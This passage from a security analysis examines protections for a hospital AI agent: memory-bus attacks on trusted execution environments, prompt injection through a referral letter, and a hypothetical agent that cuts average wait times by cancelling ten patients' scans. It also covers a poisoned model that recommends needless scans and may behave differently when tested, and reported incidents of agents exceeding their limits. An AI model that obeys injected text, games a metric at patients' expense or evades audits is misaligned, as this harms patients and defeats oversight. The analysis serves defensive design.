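Intel and AMD say that these attacks fall outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its earlier position on such attacks. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. They can reasonably argue that no product stops every attack, and that checking the freshness of a terabyte of memory would add a lot of overhead.

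De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. They say an interposer could be installed by an insider, by someone tampering with the hardware during delivery, or through access compelled by a government. Chuang and colleagues point out that chipmakers rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator.

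Some threat models for confidential computing have included physical attacks, although Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) says they have always excluded them. The 2019 work on SGX treated it as standard to assume that an attacker could tap the memory bus. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include hardware vendors, still counted watching traffic on a bus among the attacks in scope, so a customer who read its document could reasonably have expected protection against TEE.fail.

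Vendors have also marketed these protections for uses beyond what the exclusions allow. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes model owners who need cryptographic guarantees that nobody can extract their models, even from machines outside their control. It recommends processor TEEs, attestation and a key broker for organisations that run proprietary models on their own premises. Such an organisation has physical access to the server and can work on it for months. A stolen processor key would be most useful in this situation, and the model's owner would probably never know.

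Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, gives a more modest justification for the technology in remarks quoted in the Ritual employee's post. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary, and says the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On that view, it is still worth having, but its value depends on the cost of getting around it, which TEE.fail and DDRop have sharply lowered.

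AMD does sell physical protection for other chips. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes new members of its Versal family with a second layer of silicon that detects tampering and can stop the chip from starting. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and says the chips are not tamper-proof. They are meant for uses such as defence and networking equipment, and would not protect the memory bus of a rented server. A sealed enclosure around the processor and its memory, like those proposed for enforcing treaties, could protect the bus but would cost more.

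Patched processors and a list of approved machines give the hospitals good protection against a remote thief and reasonable protection against an administrator who works only through software. Against a technician with an interposer, the hospitals depend on the data centre's guards and cameras. They should therefore ask a prospective operator who can open the servers and who would know if someone did. If the owner can open them alone, confidential computing is not enough reason to send the scans there.

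## Threats that remain when the hardware works

The hospitals' agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, signs its requests with a key held there, and sends them through OpenShell and a DPU. Even if the data centre's guards are honest, nobody has stolen a key, and every chip behaves as its maker specified, the agent can still harm patients through requests that break no rule.

### A malicious instruction in a referral letter

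In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, somebody could add a paragraph to a referral letter that accompanies a scan, telling the agent to include other patients' results in its reply. The agent may follow the paragraph because its language model receives its standing instructions and the letter as one stream of text. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, counts prompt injection among the most persistent attacks on agents.

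All the proofs stay valid because none of them covers what the agent reads. The log lists Dr Osei as the subject and her agent as the actor, even though the instruction came from a stranger.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 papers on defences against prompt injection. Many defences try to recognise malicious text or train the model to ignore it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of twelve published defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

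The same paper argues that prompt injection in an agent with tools is a problem of authorisation rather than content. On this view, the hospitals should limit what the agent can do after reading the letter, whether or not the letter looks suspicious. While the agent handles one referral, the records system could let it open only that patient's file and reply only to the referring doctor's registered address. The model may still follow the instructions injected in the letter, but its request for other patients' results will fail.

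*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites attacks to get around each defence, gives this approach some support. One filter for detecting injections blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Some of the ten defences tested still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model. The benchmark makes few attempts to keep costs down, so a patient attacker might do better. *Adaptive Evaluation* calls current confidence in controls on an agent's actions premature, because researchers had mostly tested those controls against fixed attacks.

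Such controls also do not prevent all harm within the permitted task. The letter could lead the agent to describe a fracture as healthy, or to use its two further scans on the wrong leg. The hospitals could reduce this risk by splitting the work between two models. The first would have no tools. It would read the letter and fill in a form with a few fixed fields, such as the body part and an urgency from 1 to 3. The second would act on the form without seeing the letter. The form has no field that could carry an instruction to send records, though a false urgency could still get through.

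### A permitted tool used for a harmful end

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Nvidia warns that agents can stray from their tasks when they encounter a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions. HotHardware also lists conflicting policies and badly worded prompts as causes.

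Suppose the hospitals give the agent their scheduling tool and ask it to shorten the average wait for a scan. Of the forty patients on the list, thirty have waited 10 days and ten have waited 50 days, so the average is 20 days. The agent takes the ten longest-waiting patients off the list and cancels their appointments. The average falls to 10 days, but those ten patients get no scan.

The policy lets the agent cancel appointments because patients often ask it to. All ten cancellations therefore pass OpenShell and the DPU, and a TRACE record would accurately show ten permitted tool calls with the policy in force. Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* lists this as a common gap, in which a service the agent is allowed to use can have effects outside the intended controls.

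The scheduling system could require a patient's request before it accepts a cancellation, or cap the number of cancellations per day, which would need a running count like the limit on scans. The hospitals should also monitor results the agent was not asked to improve, such as the number of patients who lost an appointment and did not get another. A jump to ten would alert a manager to the problem even if nobody had foreseen it.

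For agents that change live systems, Nvidia's guidance recommends limiting access to what the task requires, independent checks, human approval of high-impact actions and planning for rollback. The hospitals can restore a cancelled appointment, but they can't undo the radiation dose from a needless CT scan, so human approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can reverse.

### A policy that grants too much

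An administrator might give the agent access to every patient's record because specifying patients one at a time is tedious. If the hospitals hold 400,000 records and the agent needs 60 on a typical day, it can read more than 6,000 times as many records as it needs.

Nvidia's design separates an agent's behaviour, the definition of its policy and the enforcement of that policy. Here only the definition is faulty, so the DPU correctly enforces a bad rule. The attestation report contains the correct hash because the administrator approved this policy. Nvidia acknowledges this in its guidance on agent stacks: "Policy can still be wrong".

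Broad policies are tempting because agents are most useful when they can read files, call services and use credentials, but the same access creates the risk, as Nvidia's OpenShell documentation explains. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a CNBC interview reported in *Segurança de agentes de IA é problema de engenharia solucionável* (2026) that the first priority was to take away all of an agent's rights, then grant only the access each task needs. For example, the records system could open one patient's file to the agent when a scan arrives and close it when the report is finished.

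OpenShell's policy prover could show the administrator that the agent can read all 400,000 records, but the administrator still has to recognise this as a mistake. If the hospitals ask only whether the agent can delete records, the prover will correctly answer "no", and they will not learn that the agent can read too many.

The hospitals could also log the agent's work for a month and remove every permission it did not use, but that may make the policy too narrow. If an unconscious patient arrives without papers, the agent may need to search by description, which it never did during that month. Many hospitals handle such emergencies with "break-glass" access, in which a clinician overrides the restriction and somebody reviews the reason afterwards. A person should also decide when to override the agent's restrictions. Under Nvidia's rules, an agent must never grant itself access, and automatic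 risk scores may reduce its authority but never increase it.

### A harmful model that passes attestation

Suppose the software company trained its model partly on past orders from clinics that earned money from every scan, and the model learned to recommend a needless second scan in certain cases where the patient's insurer pays well. Nobody intended this, but an attacker could deliberately create a similar fault by poisoning the training data.

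The model's hash matches because this is the model the hospitals approved, and the signed audit score is genuine. If the fault appears in one case in 1,000, an audit of 500 random cases has about a 61% chance of containing no example (0.999^500). The auditor would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one, and might then dismiss it as an ordinary error. If the model behaves differently when a case looks like a test, a larger audit may not help.

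Radiologists could review a random sample of the agent's orders while it is in service. Comparing the rate of second scans across insurers might also reveal a pattern that no single order shows. The hospitals could start with a few wards so that a fault would affect fewer patients.

Sometimes the right control is not to release a model. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports that OpenAI decided not to release its Astra 6.1 model to the public because of concerns about its behaviour, a decision that no hash or signature could have prompted. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* reports that OpenAI has also admitted that the industry has not solved monitoring and alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed indefinitely.

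Attestation becomes useful once somebody finds the fault. The hospitals can remove the model's hash from their approved list, and their key server and credential issuer will then refuse the model at every site, even if the company has renamed it. But any retraining changes the hash, so a new version with the same fault would need its own investigation.

### An authorised user with bad intent

Finally, suppose Dr Osei asks the agent to summarise her neighbour's record because she wants to know whether he has cancer. Her login and the agent's credential are genuine, the approved model runs unaltered, the policy allows her to read patient records, and nobody has injected an instruction.

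The identity evidence does not prevent this, but it makes it harder for Dr Osei to blame the software afterwards, because the log shows that the agent opened the file on her authority. This deters her only if she expects somebody to read the log.

To prevent a doctor from using an agent to open her neighbour's records, the records system could check whether the neighbour is registered as her patient. It could also limit the number of records each doctor can open through agents. She might read 20 records in an hour by hand, whereas an agent could summarise thousands. The limit has to cover all the agents she starts, counted together.

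Confidential computing can protect a malicious user. In its design for confidential AI data centres, Nvidia says that infrastructure providers can't trust that a customer's program is benign. Fraudsters could rent a confidential virtual machine and use a model to write false letters to patients, and the operator could not read the letters in the machine's memory. Someone who owns the hardware can also run an agent without OpenShell or a DPU. Tom's Hardware criticises Nvidia's platform for not addressing powerful AI tools in the hands of people who want to do harm.

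### Is agent safety an infrastructure problem?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute reported AI agents acting outside the boundaries set for them, mostly in tests. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Jensen Huang concludes that agent safety is an infrastructure problem better engineering can solve. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* that Huang believes stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented all the incidents so far, and that AI is "completely in our control".

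The argument that he and Nvidia make has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can rely on a model to govern itself.
2. The infrastructure determines what an agent can do.
3. Therefore, the limits belong below the model, where the agent cannot change them.

Nvidia compares this to the early web, where a page could infect a visitor's computer. Browsers solved the problem by running each page in its own sandbox instead of relying on developers' promises to behave well.

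Good evidence supports the first premise, including the 90% success rates of attacks against injection defences. Nvidia also argues that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, is a poor place for a guarantee because developers increasingly build harnesses so that users can replace their parts.

But an unreliable safeguard can still be useful. When Dr Osei asks about her neighbour, the model might refuse because of how she words the request, which a rule about file access would not cover. Nvidia also notes that the agents in the incidents were running with their models' own safeguards reduced, which weakens the incidents as evidence against those safeguards. Nvidia considers both kinds of control necessary, but treats only the infrastructure as authoritative.

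The second premise is true of files, tools and network connections if every route passes through an enforcement point. It is less true of harm that agents cause through people. If the agent convinces Dr Osei that a child's broken wrist is healthy, she may send the child home, and no restriction on the agent's connections will prevent that. The browser comparison has the same weakness. Sandboxes made it much harder for a page to infect a computer, but they did not stop fake banking pages from collecting passwords. Most web pages also need little access to a visitor's files, whereas the hospitals' agent is useless without patient records.

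Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of controlling it. This is a prediction about future systems. If he is right, the data centre's boundary may not limit what such a system can do.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to limits that somebody has foreseen and can express as rules. The author of the scheduling policy would have had to anticipate that an agent might shorten the average wait by cancelling appointments. Huang claims that containment could have prevented every incident, but the necessary rules are much easier to write once investigators know what the agents did.

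Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, quotes Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano as saying that, from what Nvidia knows, the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if AI companies had been using it early on to evaluate their models. ITPro reports this more strongly, as a claim that the platform would have prevented the breach. Nvidia does not seem to have published a reconstruction of the breach that tests either version.

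The Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'* accepts the engineering logic but objects that "containment is not alignment". Huang partly agrees. According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the Hugging Face incident revealed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. He described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. A DPU can block some of those ways, but it can't make a model avoid them, so even on Huang's account infrastructure is only part of the solution. An alliance statement published by Nvidia also lists evaluation and guardrails among the things safety depends on.

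*黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) reports that Klein pressed Huang on three further points: AI companies may be unable to judge whether their own systems are safe, competition may stop them from slowing down, and traditional software engineering may not work on AI that improves itself. On competition, Klein cited a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who said their employers were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang replied that nobody forces a company to release an untested product.

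Huang said that if companies can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* adds that he wants governments to apply existing laws and pointed to civil and criminal liability. He also supports independent safety auditors. These remedies depend on executives, courts and auditors rather than on infrastructure.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate. Hong points out that rapid AI development helps it sell chips, and that security against rogue agents would also increase demand. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Develops Tools to Tackle Rogue AI Risks* quotes Huang as saying that rigorous evaluation has increased the computing power needed to develop models tenfold. Nvidia's interest is a good reason to want tests by people outside the company, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

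The argument is convincing for rules such as "send no patient record to an unknown address", because the hospitals can write that rule exactly and the agent should have no say in whether it applies. It is unconvincing for medical judgements, such as whether a child needs another scan.

### The seven adversaries and four mechanisms

The table below assumes that the chips meet their makers' specifications, which exclude some physical attacks. Identity means a credential bound to a key in hardware. The hospitals' list of seven adversaries omits authorised users who misuse their access. Identity helps against them mainly by recording their names, and the other mechanisms help only if somebody has written a rule that covers the misconduct.

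| Adversary | Identity | Confidential computing | Isolation | Separate-processor enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside thief | Partly addressed: a copied credential is useless without the key, but a thief who takes over the agent's program can sign with it | Partly addressed: a thief on the host can't read protected memory, but can exploit a bug in the program inside | Partly addressed: gateways and output caps block or slow theft, but small files leave quickly | Partly addressed: the DPU blocks unapproved destinations, but not theft through approved ones |
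| The machine's operator | Partly addressed: the operator can't use a key held in a TEE, but may be able to use one held in a TPM | Addressed: administrators can't read the memory, and altered software fails attestation, though they can still cut the power | Not addressed: the operator usually controls the network and its gateways | Not addressed: the operator usually manages the DPU and can change its rules |
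| Another tenant | Partly addressed: the tenant can't use the agent's key, but can still spy through shared hardware | Partly addressed: encryption and access rules protect memory, but timing may leak information | Addressed: a dedicated machine has no other tenants | Partly addressed: the DPU can block connections between tenants, but not leaks through a shared chip |
| A person with physical access | Partly addressed: the chip does not release its key, but the credential may not show where the chip is | Partly addressed: removed memory modules hold only encrypted data, but Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory bus | Not addressed: network limits don't stop someone standing at the machine | Not addressed: the person can bypass the DPU with another cable |
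| A developer who misstates what runs | Partly addressed: the credential can name an approved program, but somebody has to check what that program does | Partly addressed: attestation exposes a substituted program, but not harmful code in the approved one | Partly addressed: outgoing limits can stop large hidden copies if the developer doesn't control them | Partly addressed: the DPU can block forbidden connections, but not data hidden in permitted messages |
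| The agent itself | Partly addressed: narrow permissions limit the agent, but it can misuse those it has | Not addressed: a TEE protects the agent from outsiders and does not restrict its actions | Partly addressed: the agent can reach fewer systems, but needs some connections to work | Partly addressed: limits survive if the agent takes over the server, but harmful permitted acts still pass |
| The chip's maker or supplier | Not addressed: the maker certifies the keys and could certify false ones | Not addressed: the maker controls the firmware and vouches for the reports | Partly addressed: a hidden way into the chip is harder to use without an outside connection | Partly addressed: a DPU from another company may block unexpected traffic, but one from the same maker adds little |
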